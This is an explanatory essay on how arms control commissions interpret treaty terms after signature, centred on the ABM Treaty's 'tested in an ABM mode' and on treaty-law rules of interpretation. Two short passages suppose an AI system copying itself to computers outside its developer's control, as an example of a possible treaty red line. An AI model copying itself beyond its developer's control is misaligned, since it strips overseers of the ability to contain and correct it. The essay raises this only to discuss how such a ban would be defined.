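# How arms control bodies clarify treaty definitions after signature, and whether an AI commission could do the same

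## What do treaty implementation bodies do?

Arms control treaties limit or ban weapons, but their drafters cannot foresee every weapon, test or deployment that the wording will later have to apply to. Many treaties therefore create an implementation body, which is a standing commission, group, council or conference where the parties discuss how to apply the treaty. Some of these bodies have two members and meet in private, while others have nearly two hundred members. Much of their work is routine, such as agreeing how to dismantle a launcher. Governments also turn to them when they discover that they meant different things by the same word in the treaty.

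"Tested in an ABM mode" is a phrase of that kind. It comes from the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The two governments wanted each side's retaliatory missiles to be able to get through, so they allowed each other only two small areas defended by anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), with at most 100 interceptors in each. They also worried that these limits could be evaded, because missiles built to shoot down aircraft might, with better radars, become good enough to hit incoming warheads. Article VI therefore forbade testing ordinary air defence missiles, launchers or radars "in an ABM mode", and Article II counted as an ABM radar any radar "of a type tested in an ABM mode". The treaty did not define the phrase. This mattered because, under Article II's wording, one such test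 could make every radar of that type an ABM radar, and ABM radars were unlawful almost everywhere.

The American delegation saw before signature that the phrase "tested in an ABM mode" needed clarifying. On 7 April 1972 it offered its own reading, recorded in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). A radar would count as tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it took measurements during the re-entry of a target vehicle that flew like a strategic missile, or in conjunction with the test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same range. Radars used for range safety or instrumentation were exempt. This was a unilateral statement, not a shared one. The date from which tests counted also depended on this kind of interpretation. When the Department of State restated Article II in its own analysis, it wrote "hereafter tested in an ABM mode", although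 the word "hereafter" is not in the article.

During 1973 and 1974 the United States watched Soviet missile tests and came to believe that a radar of the SA-5, an air defence system, had been tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The State Department described the episode in a July 1979 report, printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The radar might have been serving as a precision instrument for the test range, a use that even the American reading of the ABM Treaty allowed, or the tests might have been a first step towards giving the SA-5 an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) role. Soviet officials replied that they had tested no air defence radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit radars used for instrumentation. Better surveillance could have established more exactly what the radar did, but not whether that was a test "in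 an ABM mode", because the two governments had never agreed what the phrase covered. The tracking stopped a short time later, but the phrase had no agreed definition until 1978, when the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* defined it using both the purpose of a test and a list of events.

An AI red line is an AI behaviour or use that an agreement would prohibit outright, such as a system copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. Red lines would raise the same problem. A developer that provoked such copying inside a sealed laboratory to study it could reasonably argue that the ban was never meant to cover such tests.

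### Four acts that are easy to confuse

A government that brings a dispute to an implementation body may want the other parties to agree on what a word means, change a rule, settle how to carry out a task, or concede that somebody has broken the treaty. Diplomats often call all of these "clarification", though they have different requirements and different effects on the treaty.

Interpretation means stating what an existing term means without changing the obligation. The delegations that negotiated the ABM Treaty did some of this on the day of signature. Article V of the treaty forbids launchers that can fire more than one interceptor at a time. The heads of delegation added an agreed statement, a text in which both sides of a bilateral treaty record a shared reading of a provision. It said that Article V also rules out an interceptor carrying more than one independently guided warhead.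 Article V doesn't mention warheads, so a reading can evidently go beyond the text without either party calling it a new obligation.

An amendment changes the obligation itself, and the parties have to follow the treaty's amendment procedure. Under Article XIV of the ABM Treaty, an amendment enters into force in the same way as the treaty did, so both countries must ratify it. *ABM Treaty*, an overview by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the clearest example. In 1974 the two governments signed a protocol that cut the permitted areas from two to one, a change that no interpretation of the original text could have made. The negotiators had already considered this distinction in 1972 for future ABM systems "based on other physical principles". The parties would discuss limits on such systems under Article XIII, which creates the commission, and agree on them under Article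 XIV, which covers amendments.

The commission also did a lot of humbler work agreeing procedures. Article VIII requires the parties to destroy surplus ABM launchers "under agreed procedures", which did not yet exist. The commission wrote them, and they took effect when they were signed on 3 July 1974. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee received its copies seven weeks later. Procedures also create new ways to fall short of compliance. The Soviet Union reported that it had dismantled its surplus test launchers according to the new rules, but American information indicated that several did not fully conform. Although the launchers were out of action and had no strategic importance, the United States complained that the report was inaccurate.

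A compliance finding is a judgement that a party has or has not kept the treaty. Article XIII lets the commission "consider" questions of compliance but gives it no power to decide them, so in practice each government reached its own finding. In 1973 the United States noticed unfamiliar silos at Soviet missile fields. The Interim Agreement, a companion to the ABM Treaty that dealt with offensive arms, had barred new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. Soviet officials answered that the silos housed launch-control equipment. The dispute was about what the silos contained, not what counted as a launcher, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977 after further talks and intelligence. Governments were still making their own findings fifty years later. NTI's *New START Treaty* records that the State Department, not the treaty's commission,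 announced on 31 January 2023 that Russia was failing to comply by refusing inspections. The United States later added Russia's refusal to meet in the commission to its complaints.

Governments have reasons to pass one of these acts off as another. A state that could never get an amendment through its legislature may present the change as an interpretation, and a state accused of a violation may answer that the word never meant what its accuser claims. The SA-5 exchange looked like a dispute over compliance but was at least half a dispute over interpretation. Bodies also differ in whether their interpretations legally bind the parties.

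### Defining by purpose, and defining by list or measure

The kind of dispute that reaches a treaty body depends heavily on how the drafters defined what they banned. Some treaties define it by its intended purpose. Article II of the ABM Treaty defines an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles". Under the chemical and biological weapons conventions, whether a state may hold a toxic chemical or a germ depends on what it intends to use it for. The main advantage of such definitions is that they cover devices nobody has invented yet, but they also lead the parties to argue about one another's intentions.

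The best example from the 1970s is a dispute over shelters on American missile silos, which the State Department's 1979 report describes. Both of the 1972 agreements forbid "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by national technical means, such as satellites and other remote sensors. From 1973, American crews modernising Minuteman silos covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, whereas earlier shelters had measured 300 or 700. Between four and twelve silos were covered at any time, for ten days to four weeks each. The Soviet side called this deliberate concealment, while the American side said the shelters were there to keep the weather out. Both sides knew how big the shelters were and how long they stayed up, but they disagreed over what counted as "deliberate".

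In early 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union confirmed a common view that neither should use shelters that impede verification. The test was now a shelter's effect on verification rather than the motive for using it, and the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. Soviet officials said the smaller shelters still impeded verification, and after they raised the issue again in November 1978, the American side indicated that it was prepared to do without shelters.

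A definition by list or measure names items or sets a numerical limit. In 1972 the negotiators set a limit for large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. They multiplied the mean emitted power in watts by the antenna area in square metres and set the ceiling at three million. A radar that emits 30,000 watts on average through an antenna of 100 square metres is exactly at the ceiling. Two engineers with the same data will get the same answer, whatever they think of the owner's motives. The weakness of a numerical limit is that a designer can stay just under it. Reducing the radar's power to 29,000 watts brings the figure down to 2.9 million and leaves a radar that is nearly as good.

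A second difficulty is that what parties can count may differ from what they fear. Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that American planners had moved in about 1966 from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, because launchers were easier to monitor. But a limit on launchers leaves room for larger missiles. To close that gap, the Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to put a figure on "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the American delegation declared that it would treat as heavy any missile with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet side made clear that it disagreed. This one-sided definition did not constrain the SS-19, a missile large enough to alarm Washington. When the Soviet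 Union deployed it, the State Department had to concede that its size was no violation. In early 1975, the United States could only stress how much the distinction mattered to it. The negotiators of the next agreement, SALT II, finally defined the line by launch-weight and throw-weight (roughly, the payload), although weapons can be designed around numerical limits too.

Lists can also become outdated. Article II describes ABM systems as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, and the word "currently" implies that the list might change. Exceptions also often depend on purpose. The three-million limit does not apply to radars for tracking objects in outer space or serving as national technical means, so the lawfulness of a very large radar can still depend on what its owner built it for. Most working definitions similarly mix technical criteria with purpose.

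Drafters can also leave the criteria for a treaty term entirely to the implementation body. SALT II left the Standing Consultative Commission to agree on criteria for which future aircraft would count as heavy bombers. By September 1979, Graybeal said, the task had run into difficulty within the American government, which had not yet tried to negotiate any criteria with the Soviet side.

### Five bodies compared

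| Body | Treaty | Year set up | Members | Decision rule | Proceedings public? | Scientific advisers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | ABM Treaty and other US–Soviet agreements | 1972 | 2 | Both must agree | No, unless both commissioners consent | No joint board; each side brings its own experts |
| Joint Consultative Group | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) | 1990 | 22 at signature | Consensus | No, unless the group decides otherwise | No standing board |
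| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START | 2011 | 2 | Both must agree | No; dates and broad topics announced | No standing board |
| Governing organs of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 193 states, of which 41 sit on the Executive Council | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds majority on matters of substance | In part; decisions published | Yes, a standing Scientific Advisory Board |
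| Review conferences | Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | First held in 1980 | More than 180 states | Consensus in practice | Largely; final declarations published | No standing board |

Consensus here means adoption without formal objection, so any one party can block a decision. In a two-party body, this amounts to agreement between both parties. The OPCW is the only body in the table whose members can outvote a minority on a question of substance.

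The American and Soviet governments created the oldest of the five bodies, the Standing Consultative Commission, through the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972). Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, and the two sides were to meet at least twice a year, normally in Geneva. The commission's regulations let each side bring whatever advisers and experts it thought necessary, so technical knowledge entered the discussions as part of a national position.

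Visitors from Congress found the commission's privacy rule the hardest to accept. Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner in 1979, called the commission a "silent service" and told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that confidentiality had made the exchanges candid. Graybeal partly agreed. Privacy let governments raise an ambiguous event without outsiders immediately concluding that there had been a violation, but he thought the question of publishing the results should be reconsidered. The objection to privacy has some force when the result is a definition. The executive branch informed several committees of Congress of specific understandings, but other governments and the public had no right to learn what a treaty term had come to mean.

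The Joint Consultative Group oversees the CFE Treaty of 1990, in which the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact capped tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The group's first aim, according to the *Joint Consultative Group* page of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), is to "resolve ambiguities and differences in interpretation". By comparison, Article XIII of the ABM Treaty refers to situations that "may be considered ambiguous" but does not mention interpretation. The group's deliberations are confidential unless all the parties agree to release them, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*.

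### Signature, provisional application and entry into force

An implementation body may be at work before its treaty fully binds anyone. When governments sign a treaty, they fix the text and signal that they intend to join. Each state then ratifies it under its own constitutional rules, and the obligations bind as treaty law only when the treaty enters into force. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972. The US Senate approved it on 3 August, and it entered into force on 3 October, when the two governments exchanged their instruments of ratification. They had a separate understanding that, pending ratification, neither would do anything the treaty prohibited. SALT II, signed in 1979, never entered into force.

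Provisional application is a more formal way of covering the interval, in which the parties agree to apply some or all of a treaty's provisions before it enters into force. The CFE Treaty needed this because it could not enter into force until all 22 signatories had ratified it. They signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, and the *Protocol on the Provisional Application of Certain Provisions* took effect the same day for twelve months, extendable if every party agreed. It provisionally applied several provisions, including the *Protocol on the Joint Consultative Group*. During this period, the group was to work out its own rules and, at any party's request, consider issues about the provisions being applied provisionally. The rules of the Joint Consultative Group (1991), under which the chair rotates every two weeks, date from 17 July 1991, more than a year before the treaty entered into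 force in November 1992.

The parties settled one of the treaty's most serious disputes, over Soviet equipment assigned to naval units, between signature and ratification. The timing affected the bargaining because a government that has signed but not ratified can withhold ratification until the other parties offer a reading of the text that it can accept.

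## When does a body's reading bind the parties?

An implementation body's rules of procedure usually specify how it adopts decisions, but not how those decisions affect the treaty's meaning. To determine that, governments and courts use the general law of treaty interpretation, most of which is in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 31, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, read in good faith, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

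Under Article 31(3), the interpreter must also take into account any "subsequent agreement" between the parties on how to read or apply the treaty (subparagraph (a)), and "any subsequent practice in the application of the treaty" that establishes their agreement about its meaning (subparagraph (b)). Practice since signature by only some of the parties comes under Article 32. An interpreter may use it to confirm a meaning, or to find one where Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or absurd, but doesn't have to. These rules are also customary law, so they apply to states that never joined the Vienna Convention and to treaties that predate it.

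### Agreement, practice and amendment

The International Law Commission (2018), a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted thirteen conclusions on how these provisions work. It defines a subsequent agreement as one the parties reach, after concluding the treaty, on how to interpret or apply it. Subsequent practice is conduct in applying the treaty, by a government, legislature or court, that shows the parties agree.

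The dispute over shelters on missile silos illustrates the difference. The shared view that the United States and the Soviet Union confirmed in early 1977 looks like a subsequent agreement. If they had confirmed nothing but had each kept their shelters small for years because they thought the treaty required it, a lawyer could have argued that this was subsequent practice. The later American offer to do without shelters is a weaker case, because a government can make such an offer without accepting any particular reading of "deliberate concealment". According to the Commission, parties that only agree on a practical arrangement have not taken a position on what their treaty means.

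Practice is harder to prove than agreement because a shared view has to be inferred from what states did, and sometimes from their silence. Silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body gave the example of a state that learns of other states' practice in a forum where they discuss it and does not respond. A treaty commission is such a forum, so a delegation that disagrees with a reading has good reason to say so on the record.

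A state's silence about an expert report is weaker evidence that it agrees. Botswana and Namibia asked a joint commission of experts to establish facts about a disputed island. The International Court of Justice held that a state's failure to react to the findings did not amount to agreement, because both governments had treated the experts' work as preparation for a later political decision. A technical panel can therefore narrow the facts in dispute, but the governments of its members still have to adopt a reading themselves.

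An amendment differs from both because it changes the obligation. Interpretation can narrow or widen the range of possible meanings, including how much discretion the parties have, but it works within that range. The Commission's seventh conclusion presumes that parties who agree on something, or act in a certain way, intend to interpret the treaty and not to amend it. It also records that states have not generally recognised amendment by practice, and leaves amendment by agreement to the ordinary rules. The presumption helps a government when an opponent attacks its reading as a disguised amendment. It helps much less if the treaty's words cannot have that meaning, because the parties' intention to interpret does not change what the words can mean.

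It can be hard to tell where that limit lies. Under the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, an amendment enters into force once three-quarters of "the Parties who accepted" it have deposited their ratifications. The parties were unsure whether this meant three-quarters of the parties at the time of adoption or of the current parties. If a treaty had 100 parties when they adopted an amendment and has 160 now, the first method requires 75 ratifications and the second requires 120. The UN's lawyers, whose office acted as depositary, favoured the current number where a treaty was unclear. In 2011, after debating whether they needed a formal amendment, the parties decided by consensus to use the number at the time of adoption. Japan asked the meeting to record that it accepted the result "only in this particular instance". The decision can fairly be called an interpretation because the text allowed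 either method, but Japan's statement limits its value as a precedent.

### What a conference decision is worth

A conference of states parties is a meeting open to all the parties to a treaty, at which they review or implement it. According to the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018), the legal effect of a conference's decision depends first on the treaty and the rules of procedure. If these don't specify the effect, the decision can still embody a subsequent agreement, whatever its title or form, provided that it expresses "agreement in substance" between the parties on what the treaty means.

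The commentary uses the reviews of the Biological Weapons Convention as a prominent example. It cites understandings that the review conferences adopted by consensus, including one from 1991 that the ban covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as humans. This part of the conclusions does not cover the Conference of the OPCW, because its members act there as an organ of an international organisation. For such organs, the International Law Commission accepts that the organisation's practice may express agreement among the parties, subject to the organisation's own rules.

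Consensus alone does not prove that the parties agree on the substance. A state may refrain from objecting because its delegates are tired, because it is isolated, or because it is content to explain its reservations afterwards. The UN Legal Counsel has advised that a state can join a consensus and still dissociate itself from part of the text. Chairs have also declared consensus despite an open objection. In 2002, when the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity were negotiating principles on invasive species, the president closed the debate and declared the decision adopted even though Australia's representative insisted that his formal objection stood. The 2010 climate meeting in Cancún likewise adopted decisions over Bolivia's objection. Whether or not those decisions were valid under the rules of procedure, the International Law Commission does not accept that a text adopted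 over an objection records an agreement among all the parties.

Even a true agreement on what a treaty means is not automatically binding. In 2011, a working group asked the International Maritime Organization's lawyers about a proposed resolution on the meaning of the London Dumping Convention. They advised that consensus would not make it binding on every party. The Commission thought part of their reasoning was mistaken but endorsed the result. An interpreter must give an agreed reading appropriate weight, alongside the treaty's text, context and purpose, but the reading is not necessarily law in its own right. It binds the parties only if the treaty gives the body's decision that effect or the parties make a binding agreement to adopt it.

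### The whaling judgment

In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, a case that Australia brought against Japan, the International Court of Justice (2014) had to decide how much such resolutions count. The 1946 whaling convention created the International Whaling Commission, in which every party has a seat. In 1982 the commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling, but Article VIII of the convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan relied on this exception for its Antarctic programme, JARPA II, which began in 2005. The convention does not define scientific research, so the case depended on a definition by purpose.

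Australia argued that a government could permit killing whales only when non-lethal methods would not answer the research question. Article VIII does not contain that condition. Australia drew it from the whaling commission's resolutions and guidelines, which it presented as both subsequent agreement and subsequent practice under Article 31. Japan replied that the resolutions were recommendations, and that it had not supported many of them. It accepted only a duty to give them due consideration.

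The Court rejected Australia's argument. A 1995 resolution contained roughly the rule Australia needed, recommending that states allow killing only "in exceptional circumstances", for critically important questions that non-lethal techniques or existing data could not answer. But the commission had not adopted it by consensus. Many of the commission's resolutions lacked the support of all the parties, and of Japan in particular, and the Court held that these could not establish a subsequent agreement or a practice showing agreement. In 1986 the commission did adopt a resolution by consensus, but only asked governments to take into account whether non-lethal research was feasible, a weaker rule than Australia needed.

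The consensus texts still had some legal effect. The Court held that, because the parties had a duty to cooperate with the whaling commission and its scientific committee, they should give "due regard" to calls to assess non-lethal alternatives. Japan lost the case because the Court concluded that the killing was not "for purposes of" research. To decide this, the Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims, looking at such things as the number of whales killed, the method for choosing sample sizes and the scientific output. The test did not depend on Japan's own view of its programme or its officials' motives, which suggests that a court can apply a definition based on purpose without establishing what anyone privately intended.

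The judgment bound only the states in the case. But the whaling commission later called it a "highly authoritative guide" to Article VIII in its *Resolution on Whaling under Special Permit* (2014), so a ruling between a few parties can influence how a much larger membership reads a treaty.

### Should a majority's reading count?

Much of the argument for discounting majority votes comes from *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood* (2014), written in the whaling case. Of the 40 resolutions that Australia cited, Greenwood counted ten adopted by consensus, the last in 1994, and 30 by majority vote. The resolution criticising JARPA II passed by only 30 to 27, and another on whaling under special permit by 24 to 20. Greenwood thought the majority votes showed a lack of agreement, since Japan voted against almost every time.

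Greenwood also argued from the treaty's structure. The whaling commission can change the convention's binding rules only by three-quarters of the votes cast, and a state that objects is exempt. A recommendation needs a simple majority and offers no way to opt out. Giving recommendations much the same effect as binding changes, he wrote, would let states bring in changes "through the back door". The JARPA II resolution received 30 of the 57 votes cast for or against it, and a binding change would have needed 43.

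Other judges gave the votes more weight. *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* treats the commission's successive resolutions as practice that shows how the convention has evolved towards conservation, and stresses that states must consider recommendations in good faith. Judge ad hoc Charlesworth accepted that resolutions adopted by vote fall outside Article 31(3) but thought that they still had "some consequence". The International Law Commission quotes her view in its commentary, and likewise allows decisions made without full agreement to serve as supplementary evidence under Article 32.

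Requiring every party to accept a reading would also let the state with the strongest interest in a loophole keep it open by refusing to agree. Courts have sometimes tolerated small gaps in unanimity. *Loizidou* concerned how far states could restrict their acceptance of the European human rights system. In that case, the European Court of Human Rights relied on "practically universal agreement" although two states may have been exceptions, as the International Law Commission (2014) noted in an earlier draft of its commentary.

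Greenwood's argument about agreement is the more persuasive. A vote of 30 to 27 cannot show what 57 states jointly mean, and a state that joined a treaty with a protected right to object has not consented to lose that right by other means. But the vote does show that 30 governments found a reading plausible, and their reasons may be good. An interpreter can use this to choose between meanings the text already allows, but not to add a condition the text lacks, which is what Australia needed the 1995 resolution to do. The position is different if the treaty itself lets a majority decide, although a general power to vote on matters of substance does not obviously include a power to fix the treaty's meaning for states that voted against.

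### Legally and politically binding commitments

Diplomats also describe some commitments as "politically binding", meaning that a government promises to keep them but does not intend international law to govern the promise. If it breaks the promise, other governments can protest, retaliate or withdraw, but they have no legal claim for breach. A legally binding commitment gives them that claim, though there may be no court to hear it. A document's title does not settle which kind of commitment it contains, because Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever it is called.

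A political commitment can still have legal effects when it concerns the meaning of an existing treaty. The International Law Commission concluded that an agreement on interpretation need not be legally binding for an interpreter to take it into account. Suppose that 30 states have a binding treaty against AI systems copying themselves to computers outside their developers' control. The states later issue what they call a political declaration, which says that a sealed test network counts as within the developer's control. The declaration creates no new obligation, but a court applying the ban would have to consider it, because it records what all the parties take "control" to mean. If they also declared that they would stop training systems above a certain size, that would be only a political promise, because the treaty has no term about size to interpret.

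### Four questions to ask of any reading

Together, the conclusions and the whaling judgment yield a short test for the decisions of any implementation body.

1. Who agreed? Every party has to accept the reading in substance. The American definition of a "heavy" missile in 1972 fails here, because the Soviet side rejected it. The OPCW's decision on sedating aerosols in 2021 raises the same difficulty, since its members took it by vote. In a two-party commission the answer is simpler between the governments, though the US Senate later claimed a say of its own over the ABM Treaty.
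2. On what term? The decision has to address a particular provision and be specific enough to settle the point in dispute. The whaling resolution of 1986 concerned the right subject but only asked states to consider alternatives.
3. Did they intend to interpret? Parties to the tobacco control convention once listed taxes and licence fees as options for funding the regulation of tobacco products. They were offering practical help, though they implied that the options were lawful.
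4. Does the text bear the reading? The 1974 cut in ABM areas needed an amendment, since "two" cannot mean one.

A reading that passes all four can still lose its force. The parties may replace it with a new agreement, which normally governs only from then on. One party cannot simply change its mind, because good faith protects the expectations that a shared interpretation creates. Understandings that rest on practice are easier to weaken, since a clear disavowal by one party greatly reduces the significance of the parties' later conduct. Later conduct can also cast doubt on whether the parties ever agreed. If states begin to apply a provision in conflicting ways soon after a conference has interpreted it, the International Law Commission regards this as a sign that they may never have taken the decision as settling the provision's meaning.

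## How did the US–Soviet commission settle disputed terms?

The Standing Consultative Commission could adopt a reading of a treaty term only if the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted it. This made it clear who had agreed to a reading, but it also made agreement hard to reach. The two governments agreed on the meaning of "tested in an ABM mode" on 1 November 1978, more than six years after they signed the ABM Treaty, and added to that agreement in 1985. In other disputes of the 1970s they never agreed on a definition, although some of those disputes ended anyway.

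### How the commission worked

The idea of a standing commission came up in 1969, at the first session of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and both delegations soon put one into their drafts. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty gave the commission seven tasks. The parties were to exchange information voluntarily and to consider five subjects: compliance, unintended interference with satellites and other national technical means of verification, changes in the strategic situation, proposals to strengthen or amend the treaty, and proposals for new limits on strategic arms. The word "agree" appears only in the remaining task, to set procedures and dates for dismantling surplus ABM equipment.

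None of these tasks is to define the treaty's terms. The parties open the 1978 text by recording that they reached an understanding "within the framework of the Standing Consultative Commission". The authority to define terms came from the two governments, which can always agree on what their own treaty means, and the commission gave them a place to do so.

The memorandum of December 1972 also put two other agreements under the commission: the Interim Agreement on offensive arms and a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Either commissioner could call an extra session. The regulations, which the commissioners signed on 30 May 1973, have nine short paragraphs. The commissioners take turns presiding. When possible, they tell each other in advance what they want to discuss, but either may raise anything within the commission's competence, and they may write to each other between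 sessions. They may record results in English and Russian, and both texts are equally authentic. The regulations contain no voting rule, no deadline for an answer and no way to break a deadlock. According to Everard's *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, the commission also could not enforce an interpretation that the two sides had agreed on.

The delegates on both sides had little freedom. According to *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), an official description, the US president approved the American commissioner's instructions. He also decided which questions to raise, after an interagency group had reviewed the intelligence. Everard writes that officials from several agencies in Moscow worked out the Soviet positions by consensus, and the Soviet delegates delivered them.

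Minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) record how the two sides settled the wording of a paragraph on where they could dismantle old missile submarines. Late on the evening of 18 June 1974, the Soviet commissioner, Brigadier General Ustinov, read out the wording Moscow had sent. Graybeal asked to add the words "or destruction", checked that the Russian term for "plants" meant the same as the American phrase "major shipyards", and stated for the record that the Atlantic coast of the United States included the Gulf coast. The commissioners initialled the documents early the next morning.

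The procedures they initialled that night contain some exact definitions. For example, a new submarine's sea trials begin on the day it first moves under its own power away from the port where it was built or fitted out. If the submarine replaced older land-based launchers, the owner had to start dismantling those launchers by that day and finish within four months of it.

In early 1976 the Soviet Union missed the deadline for 41 launchers, and admitted it before the Americans complained. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the procedures bound both countries like any other international agreement, so the Soviet Union had failed to comply with them, although he knew of no violation of the ABM Treaty or the Interim Agreement. The executive branch had not asked the Senate to approve the procedures because they set no new limits on weapons. The commission could therefore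 make binding rules without ratification, as long as they stayed within obligations the parties had already accepted. It could also amend its own procedures, but not the treaty.

### The SA-5 radar

The SA-5 dispute was more central to the treaty. Graybeal called it one of the most delicate of the eight compliance questions the United States raised, and potentially one of the most damaging. The State Department did not think this air defence system could yet stop a strategic missile. That would have required much more testing, of a different kind, and visible changes to other parts of the system, which American intelligence had not seen.

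The Americans had weakened their own case in advance with a 1972 statement that exempted instrumentation radars. The Soviet side now described the SA-5 radar's work in the same terms. Graybeal remembered Soviet officials mentioning the American statement, while Buchheim recalled that they never referred to it but kept their language carefully consistent with it. Graybeal thought the statement "may have hurt us". The Soviet delegation could also rely on its own statement of 5 May 1972. According to the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, it had said then that the treaty did not limit the use of non-ABM radars for range safety or instrumentation.

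The tracking may well have stopped because of the American complaint, but American intelligence would have seen the same thing if the tests had simply finished. While the phrase remained undefined, either side could have begun similar tests the next year. The parties reviewed the whole treaty in the commission in November 1977 and kept discussing several provisions until the two commissioners initialled the Agreed Statement a year later.

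### What the 1978 text changed

The table compares the American reading of April 1972 with the text that both sides accepted in November 1978.

| Item | American statement, 1972: "tested in an ABM mode" if ... | Agreed Statement, 1978: "tested in an ABM mode" if ... |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | it flies against a target on a strategic missile's trajectory, or alongside an ABM test at the same range, or too high for an air defence mission | it attempts to intercept a strategic missile while an ABM radar guides it, or flies from an ABM launcher with an ABM radar guiding it |
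| Launcher | it launches an ABM interceptor | it launches an ABM interceptor |
| Radar | it measures such a target during re-entry, or takes measurements in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range | it tracks and guides an ABM interceptor, or tracks a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that is guiding an interceptor |
| Exempt radars | those used for purposes such as range safety or instrumentation | early-warning and space-tracking radars, national technical means, radars built and used only as instruments, and radars whose field of view a missile merely crosses |

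The Standing Consultative Commission's Agreed Statement defines testing in an ABM mode as testing "for the purpose of determining the capabilities" of ABM equipment to counter strategic missiles in flight, and counts only tests after 26 May 1972. A target rocket counts as a strategic missile if it flies like one during the part of the flight that matters for the test. Without this rule, a government could have practised against cheap targets and claimed that no strategic missile was involved.

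The list then gives separate criteria for missiles, launchers and radars, none of which depends on whether an interception succeeds. Their main strength is that they describe events an observer might detect, but they are partly circular. A missile meets the test if an ABM radar guides it, and a radar meets the test if it guides an ABM interceptor. If a country hit a strategic missile with an air defence missile guided by an air defence radar, neither criterion, read literally, would apply, because none of the equipment was ABM equipment to begin with. To address this, the drafters required the parties to apply the list in the light of Article VI, which forbids giving air defence equipment the ability to counter strategic missiles. The parties therefore still have to consider what the equipment is for, or what it can do.

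In agreeing to the 1978 definition, the United States gave up a large part of its own. Under the American reading of 1972, measuring a target during re-entry was enough to count as a test in an ABM mode. The 1978 definition also required the radar to be guiding an interceptor, or working with an ABM radar that was guiding one. The State Department's public account of the SA-5 tracking describes neither, so the tracking would probably not have counted as a test under the new definition.

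Washington obtained a rule against the activity that had alarmed it in Section III, which covers air defence radars at test ranges. Both parties commit not to use these radars as range instruments to measure strategic missiles in flight, which is almost exactly what the SA-5 radar seemed to have been doing. The exemption for instrumentation radars also became tighter. In 1972 it had covered any radar used for instrumentation, but now the radar also had to be built for that purpose and used for nothing else, so no ordinary air defence radar could qualify. Moscow accepted these rules without having to concede that it had tested anything in an ABM mode.

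It is debatable whether Section III interprets the treaty. No article of the ABM Treaty expressly forbids using an air defence radar to measure a missile. Section III's ban can be defended as a way of carrying out Article VI, but it looks more like a new rule of conduct than a definition of a term. The drafters seem to have noticed the difference, since the document's title lists the use of air defence radars separately from the treaty provisions it clarifies. Neither government treated any part of the document as an amendment.

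The exclusions needed further explanation. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) and *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (Ustinov, 1978) were identical and delivered on the same day, so neither side could later dismiss the explanation as the other's opinion. The commissioners agreed that a missile passing through a radar's field of view is not the same as the radar tracking it. They also applied the treaty's limit of three million on radar power times antenna area to instrumentation radars. A phased-array instrumentation radar above the limit could be located only at an ABM test range. One below the limit could also be located where strategic missiles came down in tests if it measured those missiles, and almost anywhere if it did not. Both commissioners said their governments would apply the whole understanding from that day, so it took effect without ratification.

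The parties left two questions open. If either side developed an interceptor that could find its target without guidance from an ABM radar, they would discuss in the commission how the phrase applied. They would also discuss any radar whose tracking of strategic missiles was ambiguous, and resolve the matter "on a mutually acceptable basis". This agreement to negotiate gave neither side an answer if the negotiation failed. But it established that these cases were unsettled, so neither government could easily claim that the 1978 text already permitted its new interceptor.

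The Agreed Statement also settled where the test ranges were. In April 1972, the American delegation had named Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, as the only Soviet ABM range, and the Soviet delegation had neither confirmed nor denied it. In October 1975, a new ABM radar appeared on the Kamchatka Peninsula. Soviet officials said Kamchatka had already been a range when the treaty was signed, and an older ABM radar there gave this claim some support. The Agreed Statement listed two ranges for each country, with Kamchatka as one of the Soviet ranges.

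For future ranges, the commission read the treaty's words "additionally agreed" loosely, to mean something close to "notified". The American delegation had said in 1972 that a new range would need both governments' prior agreement. Under the 1978 text, a government could start building a range and notify the other government up to thirty days later. Once it had answered any questions, the range would count as "additionally agreed". One can still say that each government consented in advance to any range consistent with the rest of the treaty.

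### The 1985 addition

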